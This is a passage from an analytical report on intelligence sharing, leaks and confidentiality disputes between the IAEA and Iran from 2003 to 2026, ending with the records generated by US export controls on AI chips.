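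Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer accusations in papers it was not allowed to keep. It accepted that some of the facts in them were accurate, but said they concerned civil or conventional military work. This admission helped the analysts more than a flat denial would have, because it confirmed details that a forger would have had to know. Still, originator control had weakened the Agency's first step. An innocent state needs to examine a page to prove that the signature on it is false, but showing the page to a guilty state might reveal who copied it. The IAEA could question Iran about the contents, but it could not resolve this conflict without the supplier's consent.

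Amano responded by looking for more sources. In the annex to his November 2011 report, he stated that more than ten member states had supplied information, and that the Agency had added material from its own inquiries and from Iran. The "alleged studies" papers alone filled over a thousand pages. He judged the information "overall, credible". Some of the member states may have relied on the same sources, however, and the annex doesn't name them, so other governments had to trust that the secretariat had checked for overlap. Hibbs calls publication a calculated risk for Amano, and contrasts it with ElBaradei's rejection of the intelligence on Iraq eight years earlier.

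In 2015, Iran agreed to answer the Agency's questions as part of its nuclear deal with six powers, which made a fuller test of the intelligence possible. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* describes the annex's twelve subjects and the final assessment of each. The table covers eight of the subjects.

| Subject | The Agency's assessment in December 2015 |
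|---|---|
| Management | Before 2003 Iran had an organised structure suited to coordinating nuclear weapons work |
| Gchine uranium mine | Activities matched Iran's explanations and declarations |
| Uranium metal | No indication that Iran had acted on a document describing how to make it |
| Detonators | Features relevant to a nuclear explosive; some of Iran's explanations were inconsistent |
| Explosives chamber at Parchin | Samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building; no definite finding on what had happened there |
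| Computer modelling | Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009 |
| Neutron initiator | Some indicators were weaker than the Agency had earlier thought |
| Preparations for a test | No new information since 2011 |

The Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible indications of such work after 2009, and the Board unanimously closed the inquiry. The intelligence held up fairly well on organisation and computing, but less well on materials. These results do not settle how accurate the 2011 annex was, because the Agency was still partly judging the same documents, and Iran had carried out extensive building work at Parchin before inspectors could take samples.

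### The archive from Tehran

In early 2018 Israeli agents removed about half a ton of nuclear files from Tehran. Israel shared the material with the IAEA, and Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, announced the operation on 30 April. FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank, wrote that the archive identified facilities, equipment and activities that the Agency had not known about. An archive that a hostile service has stolen and selected is open to suspicion because the service could have added a forgery or left out papers that supported Iran's case.

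In September 2018 Netanyahu complained at the UN General Assembly that months had passed and the IAEA had not asked Iran a single question. Amano replied that the Agency "does not take any information at face value", as quoted by the Crisis Group. In January 2019, according to the Arms Control Association, the Agency asked Iran whether a warehouse at Turquzabad had held nuclear material or equipment, and Iran denied it. In February inspectors raised satellite images that showed containers leaving the site, and asked for access. They took environmental samples and found processed uranium.

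A year later the Agency asked to visit two more places, Varamin and Marivan, and Iran refused. In an official communication, Iran argued that papers "based on the intelligence services' fabricated information" did not oblige it to consider such a request. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to allow the visits. Russia and China voted against, and seven members, including India, South Africa and Niger, abstained. Iran gave the inspectors access that summer, and samples from both places also contained processed uranium.

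The results differed by site. The Agency assessed that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. Iran said the site had made sodium sulphate, but the Agency rejected this explanation because it matched neither the satellite images nor the samples. Iran attributed the uranium found at Marivan to a mine and laboratory formerly run by another state. The Agency called this "possible" and said in May 2023 that it had no more questions, although it had assessed that Iran conducted explosive experiments there. It concluded that Iran should have declared work on uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian. The source of the uranium at Turquzabad was still unexplained in November 2024. The Board's non-compliance finding of June 2025 followed from this investigation.

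The archive is the best example of using intelligence as a tip, because even a reader who distrusts all of it has to explain the uranium. Iran suggested that saboteurs had planted the uranium, but offered no evidence. Samples alone can show that uranium was present, but not who brought it there or why. To determine that, the Agency still needed the documents, satellite images and Iran's own answers.

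### Does better protection bring more intelligence?

In a 2019 study, Carnegie and Carson tested whether governments share more intelligence when the Agency keeps secrets better, which none of these cases can show. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed all known proliferation cases. *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma* lists their sources as released CIA files, IAEA documents, the US National Archives and two research collections in Washington. Carnegie and Carson conclude that when the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

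Both results fit the theory that a trusted secretariat can ease the disclosure dilemma, but the timing makes them hard to interpret. The Agency tightened its procedures in the years after the Iraqi discovery, just as the Cold War ended and inspectors gained new rights, and either of those two changes alone could have increased sharing. In their book, Carnegie and Carson treat the end of the Cold War as a rival explanation and distinguish American allies from other states. This helps because their theory predicts most of the extra sharing where Washington wants a violator exposed, whereas a general easing of tensions should have affected friends and rivals alike. The problem partly remains, because the set of states that Washington worried about was also changing.

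The data also have gaps. Researchers learn of secret disclosures through leaks, memoirs and declassified files, and a body that keeps secrets well leaves fewer of these. Recent sharing would therefore look rarer than it was. Correcting for this would probably strengthen the evidence that protection encourages sharing, so that finding is reasonable to accept. The claim that protection reduces proliferation is less certain, because a fall in suspected facilities could mean that better intelligence deterred governments from building them, or that the builders had learned to hide them.

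Evidence from war crimes prosecutions supports the same conclusion. Carnegie and Carson describe how American officials withheld intelligence on atrocities from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. After the prosecutors adopted procedures to protect it, the officials shared more, which helped the prosecutors indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

Carnegie and Carson say governments gain influence over the agenda by sharing intelligence selectively. Secrecy also makes this influence difficult for other members to notice, let alone measure. The 2018 archive shows both the influence and one limit on it. Israel chose the subject, and without its agents the Agency might never have looked at Turquzabad. But the secretariat decided when to question Iran and which answers to accept. It eventually dropped its questions about Marivan, an outcome less damaging to Iran than Israel might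 have hoped.

### The charge of "intelligence-driven" safeguards

The dispute over this influence came into the open in 2012. The IAEA had been moving from standard inspections, based mainly on what plants a country had, to a plan for each country based on everything known about it. It called this the state-level concept and had earlier spoken of "information-driven" safeguards, which Russian diplomats changed to "intelligence-driven". Hibbs traces Moscow's unease partly to how the Agency had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. American intelligence had also surprised Moscow in 2009 by revealing a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordo. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, went further and told the Board that Western countries wanted to enter "the national security domain of member states, mainly developing countries", without restriction.

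Amano reported to the Board in 2013, and after critics asked for more, the secretariat held six technical meetings with members between January and July 2014. In the document that followed, the IAEA promised that the state-level concept would create no new rights or obligations. By then it had put individual plans into effect for only 53 states. It listed six technical factors that could influence a country's plan, such as its fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting system, and said the list was complete. It also promised to analyze any information thoroughly before acting on it and to keep the Board informed about its use of third-party information.

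These assurances address the charge that a tip from Washington alone could trigger an inspection. But they don't let a sceptical government check that the Agency keeps its word, because the people who review each evaluation work in the same department as the people who write it. Maslov and Ustinov therefore want the secretariat to describe in detail how it filters and corroborates what it receives. A yearly count of tips received, dismissed and confirmed would be a modest start. It would reveal few secrets, though it might expose some sensitive information if only two or three governments were supplying tips.

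Russia has also asked for a stricter rule, under which the secretariat would take third-party information into account in planning inspections, and especially in drawing conclusions, only if it is ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. American officials rejected this as an attempt to undo decades of progress. The rule would damage planning, because a government that expected an open discussion of its tip would often withhold it, and inspectors would not know where to take samples. It would restrict conclusions less than it might seem. The Agency could have defended its finding about Varamin largely from samples and satellite images, although its case on the "alleged studies" would have been much harder to defend because the most important evidence was in documents it could not release.

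Acton defends sharing because intelligence agencies and verification bodies have complementary strengths. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of cheating, while verification bodies have the legitimacy to inspect a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. He notes that arms control agreements generally permit sharing, and he wants steps to make it more common and less controversial. His argument is persuasive where inspectors can get in but weaker where they can't, as in Syria after 2008, because the international body then has to endorse a judgement that other governments cannot replicate.

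### When intelligence flowed outward

Critics of intelligence sharing could cite the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors ended up serving a national intelligence service. The Security Council created UNSCOM after the Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts and continued to pay them, and the United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it. To find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, inspectors also brought in equipment to intercept Iraqi communications, and they relied on governments to help decode them.

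In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this arrangement to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had allowed the inspections to be used that way. Many of the details are still disputed. The inspectors had already left Iraq by then, and the reports made it politically impossible for the commission to return.

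The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC, and required that its staff be UN employees. Blix, who led it, decided that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but would get none in return. A small office, much like the two-person unit he had proposed in Vienna eight years earlier, received the tips. When inspections resumed in 2002, his teams went to sites that intelligence services had suggested. Blix said afterwards that they had found anything in only three cases, and that none of the finds involved weapons of mass destruction.

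Under a one-way rule, the IAEA doesn't tell intelligence services what its inspectors found, so a service can't use the findings to correct a bad source and may lose interest in helping. The rule also doesn't cover official reports. IAEA staff may refuse to tell an intelligence officer what they saw at a plant, but if the Director General includes it in a report to the Board, the officer's government will receive the report too.

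## Leaks and suspicions in the Iran case

Journalists obtain the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran so regularly that nobody disputes the leaks. There is also good evidence, most of it unpublished, that Iran obtained confidential Agency papers. Iran accuses the Agency of passing secrets to Israel, but the documents it has published so far do not show this. Different people would be to blame in each case, so a rule that stopped one kind of leak might do nothing about the others.

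### Restricted reports in the press

On 12 September 2005, Iran complained that Western media always published the Director General's restricted reports before the Board met to discuss them. It asked the Director General to consider its national security, given "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, repeated the complaint in a February 2021 letter circulated by the IAEA and wrote that the concern had only grown. He blamed GovAtom, the website where member governments read the reports, and the Security Council, which he said released them before the Board had agreed to publication. He also promised legal action over a leaked report, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. The leakers are anonymous, so it would have been hard to identify anyone to sue.

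The leaks have continued, often on the day a report goes out. On 12 November 2025, The Washington Times (2025) described a confidential report first covered by the Associated Press. According to the report, inspectors had visited only 13 Iranian sites since June, none of them bombed. On 27 February 2026, the day the Agency issued another confidential report, Dawn carried a Reuters story about it, *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026). That report drew attention to Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium close to bomb grade. In November 2026 the Associated Press also had the latest report on the day it went out. Its story, carried by Boston 25 News as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, disclosed that the inspectors did not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant or whether it contained nuclear material.

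Non-Western media now publish such papers too. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, printed a long version of the same November report, which it said it had received exclusively. The Lebanese broadcaster Al-Mayadeen published letters between Iran and Rafael Grossi, the Director General, soon after the Agency sent them to its members. Al-Manar's *AIEA* (2026) summarises them. Neither outlet named its source. The speed of all these stories suggests that journalists have regular contacts among the reports' recipients, but it doesn't show which governments those recipients work for.

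The IAEA's reports on Iran do not stay secret for long. A September 2025 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is now on the Agency's website, still marked "For official use only". A June 2026 report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), has the same marking and is on the Iran Watch website.

Iran itself has discussed restricted reports in public. Three days after the Agency's long report of 31 May 2025, Iran sent a rebuttal that went through the text almost paragraph by paragraph and quoted several sentences. At Iran's request, the Agency circulated the rebuttal for general distribution as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). Three days later, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) published *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards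 Report May 2025*, which summarised all 22 pages of the Agency's report, including how Iran had sorted 13 shipping containers from Varamin by contamination and classed five of them as essential.

It is hard to say how much these press leaks have harmed Iran's security. The 2005 complaint linked them to the danger of armed attack, and Israel and the United States did attack twenty years later. But both countries belong to the Agency, and the United States has a seat on the Board, so both could learn what the reports contained without the leaks. Press leaks give the information to everyone else, including commercial rivals, armed groups and the public. They also let the first journalists to see a report shape the debate before the Board meets, which is a real grievance but not one about security.

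### The 2012 graph and the Parchin document

Someone who leaks a single document, rather than a whole report, can choose the argument readers see instead of letting them judge the Agency's. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph from officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme, who presented it as an Iranian computer calculation of a nuclear explosion. The graph had curves for power and energy, which can be checked against each other because energy is power added up over time. Two physicists pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the curves were wildly inconsistent, which suggested careless work or a hoax.

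Western diplomats told the *Guardian* that they suspected Israel of the leak, but nobody has published proof. The leak was awkward for the Agency, which had described Iranian computer modelling in its November 2011 report, because the public now judged the subject by one faulty graph. This made the accusation easier to dismiss, but the Agency concluded in 2015, on wider evidence, that Iran had indeed modelled a nuclear explosive device.

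In the second case, in August 2015, the Associated Press obtained a document on a confidential arrangement between Iran and the Agency for checking the military site at Parchin. Iranian experts were to collect soil samples, photographs and video with Iranian equipment and pass them to the inspectors, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. The US Congress was reviewing the new nuclear deal with Iran at the time, so the document was useful to the deal's opponents. Again, nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

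Amano, then Director General, objected that people were misrepresenting the arrangement, but said he was legally obliged to keep it confidential, so he could not publish the rest of it in his own defence. On 25 August Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, said that Iran would not accept "any kind of leakage of classified information by anyone". The leak damaged public confidence in the inspection, but Iran still let the sampling go ahead, and the Agency used the results in its assessment that December.

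### Agency papers in Iranian hands

Information also went from Vienna to Tehran. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) described papers that Israeli intelligence acquired in 2018. According to these papers, Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006 and wrote notes on them. The officials said they got the reports through "intelligence methods". They discussed how to answer the Agency's investigators, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

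Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, released copies of the Persian-language papers. The South China Morning Post reported that some were stamped "secret", that they could not be authenticated immediately, and that Iran's foreign minister dismissed the allegations as "lies". Israel had an obvious interest in the story and chose which papers to release. But outsiders can examine the documents, which gives the claim more support than an anonymous briefing would.

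*Gchine Coverup Part 3*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, uses the same papers to trace what the Institute regards as an Iranian cover story about the Gchine uranium mine. In 2015 the Agency found that activities at Gchine matched Iran's explanations. If Iranian officials had read the Agency's papers before preparing those explanations, the match would be much weaker evidence of honesty than it seemed.

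An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker. Suppose inspectors think a site is equally likely to be innocent or guilty. An innocent operator answers their questions consistently 90% of the time. A guilty one who doesn't know the questions in advance manages it 30% of the time. After a consistent answer, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%

If the guilty operator has seen the questions and can answer consistently 85% of the time, the probability is

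0.85 / (0.85 + 0.9) = 49%

The inspectors have then learned almost nothing from the interview. Unless they know about the theft, they will still believe that the risk has fallen to 25%, so they are worse off than if they had not held it.

The Agency made its own accusation in its report of 31 May 2025, stating that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents, and that this could undermine its work in the country. According to Albright and colleagues, the documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask, and the report did not explain how Iran had obtained them. Iran could have got them from an employee, from a member state's delegation or by breaking into the computer system.

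IFP News' *IAEA says Iran obtaining agency’s documents is ‘bad’, shows poor collaboration* reports that Grossi discussed the matter further at a press conference on 9 June. He said that it dated back a few years and that the Agency had established "with all clarity" that its documents were in Iranian hands. A journalist asked whether these were originally Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the Agency. Grossi said no, and added that the Agency received documents from member states and also produced its own assessments. His answer leaves open whether the papers in Tehran included intelligence from member states. If they did, the theft was worse than the loss of an inspector's notes, because Iran could have used that intelligence to look for the informants.

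Iran had already denied the charge in its rebuttal of 3 June. It called the wording slanderous, complained that the Agency had presented no proof, and demanded that the Agency withdraw the accusation. Iran was right that the Agency had not made its proof public, but the Agency may have withheld it because publication could reveal how it had discovered the theft. A formal finding by an institution that has to go on working with Iran deserves considerable weight, and the papers from 2004 to 2006 make it more plausible, but no outsider can check it. The finding also played little part in the Board's decision that month. The four Western governments based their draft resolution on other failings in the same report.

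### The charge that the Agency helps Israel

Since at least 2012, Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of exposing their scientists. In January of that year a bomb in Tehran killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iranian officials said he had recently met IAEA inspectors. In September Fereydoun Abbasi, who headed Iran's atomic energy organisation and had survived an attempt on his own life, told the IAEA General Conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. The officials published no evidence in either case that an inspector had passed on a name.

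Attackers could also have found names elsewhere. A 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution listed Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's past weapons work who was assassinated in 2020. But a published name doesn't give an attacker a home address or daily route, so the listing doesn't rule out help from inside the Agency.

In June 2025 Iran announced that its intelligence service had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli files. On 10 June, the Fars news agency quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source as saying the files proved that the Agency had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel through secret channels. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* repeated the claim, along with an allegation that the Agency had disclosed the names of scientists who were later assassinated. Two days later, Iranian media published the first documents. The Tasnim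 news agency, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, wrote that they showed Grossi carrying out Israel's orders, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025).

The documents did not support that accusation. They included emails in Hebrew and a letter from Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the Agency, asking Grossi for a meeting. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) dates the request to 10 May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and it is ordinary diplomacy for one ambassador to ask another for a meeting. He did not become Director General until December 2019.

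The Jerusalem Post described the rest as public records of Grossi's visits, routine correspondence and private emails that someone may have hacked. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* found mainly the envoy's personal correspondence, and JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence. All three outlets are Israeli or sympathetic to Israel. But Iranian reports also describe the letter as requesting a meeting, so the two sides disagree mostly about how to interpret it.

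Evidence of a leak would be more convincing if the Israeli files contained an Iranian letter that the Agency had kept to itself, along with something showing who sent it to Israel. The letter alone would leave other explanations open. In a later release, Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, said that the Israeli files contained photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, and alleged that Israel had spied on the Agency. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports this without confirming it. If Khatib was right, Israel could have taken Iran's letters without help from anyone at the Agency. Israel can also read whatever the Agency circulates to all members, including the many letters that Iran asks it to circulate.

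Iran presumably had strong reason to publish its best evidence before the Board voted on 12 June. Its choice of these documents makes it less likely that it had anything better, though it may have withheld more damaging files to protect its sources. No published evidence proves the charge.

### Why inspectors lost access

Iran often restricted inspections before the war, but they were still numerous. Iran, drawing on the Agency's figures, reported 493 inspections in 2024, which took inspectors 1,260 working days. The table lists the main losses of access since 2021 and the reason Iran or the Agency gave for each.

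| Date | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol | US withdrawal from the nuclear deal and Europe's failure to keep its commitments |
| Before June 2025 | Iran barred several experienced inspectors | European states' "political action" on the Board |
| June 2025 | The Agency halted its work and withdrew all inspectors | Safety during the Israeli and US strikes |
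| July 2025 | Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation | The Agency's failure to condemn the strikes, and safety |
| November 2025 | Iran ended an agreement on resuming inspections | A new Board resolution |
| February 2026 | The Agency halted its work again | New US and Israeli strikes |
| November 2026 | Iran refused to discuss technical arrangements for inspections | US threats of further attacks |

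None of Iran's stated reasons is a leak. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the reasons for the 2025 law, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* covers the end of the inspection agreement that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had signed in Cairo in September 2025. Governments don't always give their real reasons. Iran may have barred the most experienced inspectors because they were effective, and suspicion of the Agency probably made the 2025 law easier to pass.

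But the timing also counts against leaks as the main cause of the collapse in access. Iran had complained about leaks since 2005, yet over the next twenty years it admitted inspectors in large numbers and, from January 2016, voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol. Access collapsed when the bombing began, although the reports were leaking much as before.

Two events of 2026 support the same conclusion. On 17 June, according to Tabnak's version of the November report, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that provided for diluting Iran's enriched uranium on site under the Agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over three weeks later. For a while, Iran had apparently been willing to let the Agency return to its most sensitive material without any published change in the confidentiality rules. In September and October, inspectors also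 did their usual work at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian uranium. Information from Bushehr was just as likely to leak, but its disclosure would have done less harm.

In the earlier formula, the war raised C, the harm a leak would do, more than L, its probability. A report that gives the location of a uranium store is awkward for a government at peace, but if that government expects another air raid, the report could lead to the loss of the uranium and the people who work there. The Agency's February 2026 report, which pointed to Isfahan, reached the press one day before the United States and Israel began a new war on 28 February. There is no evidence that the press coverage helped them choose targets, and they could read the report themselves, but this is unlikely to reassure Iran.

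The Board first found Iran non-compliant the day before Israel started bombing, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* points out, and the finding concerned the unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The attacks therefore cannot explain it, although Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed any "non-compliance" on them after the Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. His argument has more force against the later demands for access to bombed plants.

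The referral did not bring the inspectors back. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Najafi says Iran will cooperate only as far as "circumstances and safety permit". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the resolution "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China could block action in the Council.

### The letters of November 2026

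On 6 November 2026, the US military offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about the "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel" of Iran's nuclear programme. The Straits Times reported the terms in *Iran slams US’ ‘repugnant’ $25 million reward for nuclear info*, whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The State Department runs the scheme through Rewards for Justice.

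In a letter to the Agency the same day, Iran called the protection of confidential safeguards information a matter of vital national security and warned that unauthorised disclosure, or even public comment, could do irreparable harm. On 10 November it wrote again about the reward, asking Grossi to reaffirm the confidentiality and independence of the Agency's work, ensure that nobody disclosed or exploited safeguards information, and raise the safety of Iran's nuclear scientists with the Board. Araghchi also wrote to the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. In Tehran Times' *Araghchi urges UN, IAEA to condemn US reward offer*, he argues that it is contradictory to demand normal inspections while sabotage and assassination threaten the people and plants concerned.

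Grossi replied on 12 November that the Agency would strictly respect its confidentiality commitments. He added that he would continue to give the Board factual reports, as its resolutions required. Those reports would give the Board, including the United States, part of the information he had promised to protect.

The reward offer gives everyone with detailed knowledge of an Iranian plant, including inspectors, a strong incentive to sell that knowledge, though there is no public evidence that anyone at the Agency has responded to it. Iran reasonably asked what protection the Agency had against this. It also used its letters to explain why it would not let the inspectors in. On 11 November it wrote that talks on technical arrangements were impossible until the "root causes" of the situation had been dealt with. A few days later Gharibabadi, by then deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors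 would not see the damaged plants until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition (2026). Better secrecy at the Agency would not meet these conditions.

Najafi asked the Board that month whether information from inspections could help to prepare new strikes. *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026), from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, adds that Iran would decide on each inspection request separately. Inspection information could help an attacker, at least in principle. If inspectors confirm that a tunnel holds enriched uranium and the Director General reports it, a government considering an attack learns something useful without any leak, because the rules entitle it to read the report.

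In a September 2026 note, which Tabnak published, Iran also accused Grossi of helping people with hostile intentions by publicly discussing whether force could remove its enriched uranium. Such remarks may be unwise, but they needn't reveal confidential information, and no classification rule would prevent them.

### Iran's thirteen proposals

Iran ended its 2021 letter with thirteen proposals, which the table groups by subject. The Agency does not appear to have answered them one by one in public.

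| What Iran proposed | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Urgent talks, a briefing for Iran on how the Agency protects its information, and a visit by an Iranian delegation | Could build trust, but might also reveal weaknesses in the Agency's security |
| No detailed findings in reports or technical briefings | Would make every leak less harmful, but leave the Board unable to judge for itself |
| "Confidential" stamps on all reports, and publication only with Iran's consent | Would hardly affect leaks, but would give Iran a veto over the official text |
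| Reports for Board members only, an overhaul of GovAtom, and secure delivery to the Security Council | Fewer readers, though several of Iran's opponents would still be among them |
| Reminders to member states, investigation of breaches, a complaints procedure for current and former staff, and a confidentiality commission | Would give someone the job of finding out who leaked |
| Regular briefings to members and a section in the annual report | Would show members whether the Agency was acting on complaints |

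The proposals on investigation are the strongest. Iran wanted a commission to monitor confidentiality, settle disputes and recommend improvements, modelled on the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Such a commission would have helped both sides in 2025, when the Agency accused Iran of taking its papers and Iran accused the Agency of giving letters to Israel. A few people whom both sides trusted could have examined the evidence without publishing it. They would still have needed governments to cooperate, and a government that had leaked a report would have had little reason to do so.

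Iran also demanded a prompt investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, and of whether former officials could still open GovAtom. Iran had complained about him repeatedly, but the letter gives no example of a secret he disclosed. Heinonen later wrote about Iran's programme with analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security. This was not a breach if he relied on public or independently obtained material. Only someone who could compare his writing with the Agency's files could tell whether he did, and a fair procedure would have protected both him and Iran.

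Restricting reports to the Board would have reduced the readership considerably. The United States would still have received them, but Israel, which had no seat on the Board, would have needed a friendly member to pass them on. The restriction would also have had to end if the Board found non-compliance, because it must report such a finding to every member. The Agency would have to think hard about the proposed visit, which would show its security arrangements to a government that it believes has been collecting its documents.

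The most far-reaching proposal was to omit all detailed findings from reports and briefings. The obvious objection is that the Board needs detail to judge a case, and it has asked for more. According to the IAEA's May 2025 report, the Board in November 2024 requested a comprehensive assessment of Iran's undeclared material and a "full account" of its cooperation. A year later, the Board asked for details of Iran's centrifuge stock and the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of its uranium.

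Iran has weakened its own case for brief reports. In its rebuttal of June 2025, it repeatedly complains that the Agency made accusations without supporting documents. Iran could reply that it wanted to see the evidence itself, not to have it sent to every government, which is compatible with asking for brief reports. But the governments that vote on a resolution also need evidence. If the Director General had told them only that Iran's explanations were "not credible", a sceptical member would have had to take his word for it or vote against him.

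Governments need some details about Iran's nuclear material to assess the danger, but not others. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. A government can't assess the danger without knowing the amount and the enrichment level. It can do so quite well without knowing which tunnel the uranium is in, which is what an attacker would most like to know. It also doesn't need the questions that inspectors plan to ask next month, or the name of the engineer they want to interview. The Board's request of November 2025 asked for locations along with everything else, even though some of the governments receiving the answer had already bombed the sites.

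## What information chip export controls produce and who may lawfully share it

Export controls leave records at every stage between the chip plant and the data centre, and no single government or firm holds them all. Suppose a US company wants to sell restricted AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The company applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and names the buyer and the intended use. It files the shipment's details electronically before the chips leave. Carriers, customs offices and warehouses add their own records, and the data centre should have a list of the chips' serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could trace a sample of chips through all these records.

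### Who holds what

The records of where chips go have gaps. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. BIS can add up what exporters have shipped to a customer, but that total doesn't show what is in the customer's building today. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. A scheme for approved foreign data centres did require them, along with half-yearly reports, but the United States abolished it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

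The same November rule creates other records. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

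National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American exporters will therefore hold details of a Malaysian data centre's customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, in which case it reports monthly instead.

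Chip factories also hold records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and for the firms that package the chips. Since November 2026 both have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has an approved or authorised status. At the other end of the supply chain, cloud companies already record chip-hours, hardware types and power use to bill their customers, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

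Importing states may know less than anyone else in the supply chain. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies buying Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. If a control board were broadened to include importing states, its American officials might know more about Malaysia's data centres than the Malaysian delegate did.

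In the table below, diversion means moving a controlled item to an unauthorised user or use, and diversion intelligence is information on who is diverting chips, by what route, and how the holder knows this. Capacity data are figures on how many chips or components a plant or firm can make, including yields (the share of chips that work) and expansion plans. Allocation data are figures on how many chips each customer has ordered, been promised or received. The last two columns are judgements and assume a board that rules on violations and hears complaints about access.

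| Information | Who holds it | Who is harmed if it gets out | How fast it goes stale | Does a board need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications and refusals | Exporters, licensing governments | Seller and buyer, whose rivals learn of the deal | Months for a pending deal, years for a refusal | Totals by country, and the reasons in a disputed case |
| End-user checks | Exporters, licensing governments, data centres | Buyers and their customers, including innocent ones | Months, as owners and customers change | The result, but seldom the file |
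| Shipment and serial-number records | Manufacturers, exporters, carriers, customs | Buyers, and inspectors if smugglers copy the numbers | Days for a shipment; a serial number lasts as long as the chip | No, but its inspectors do |
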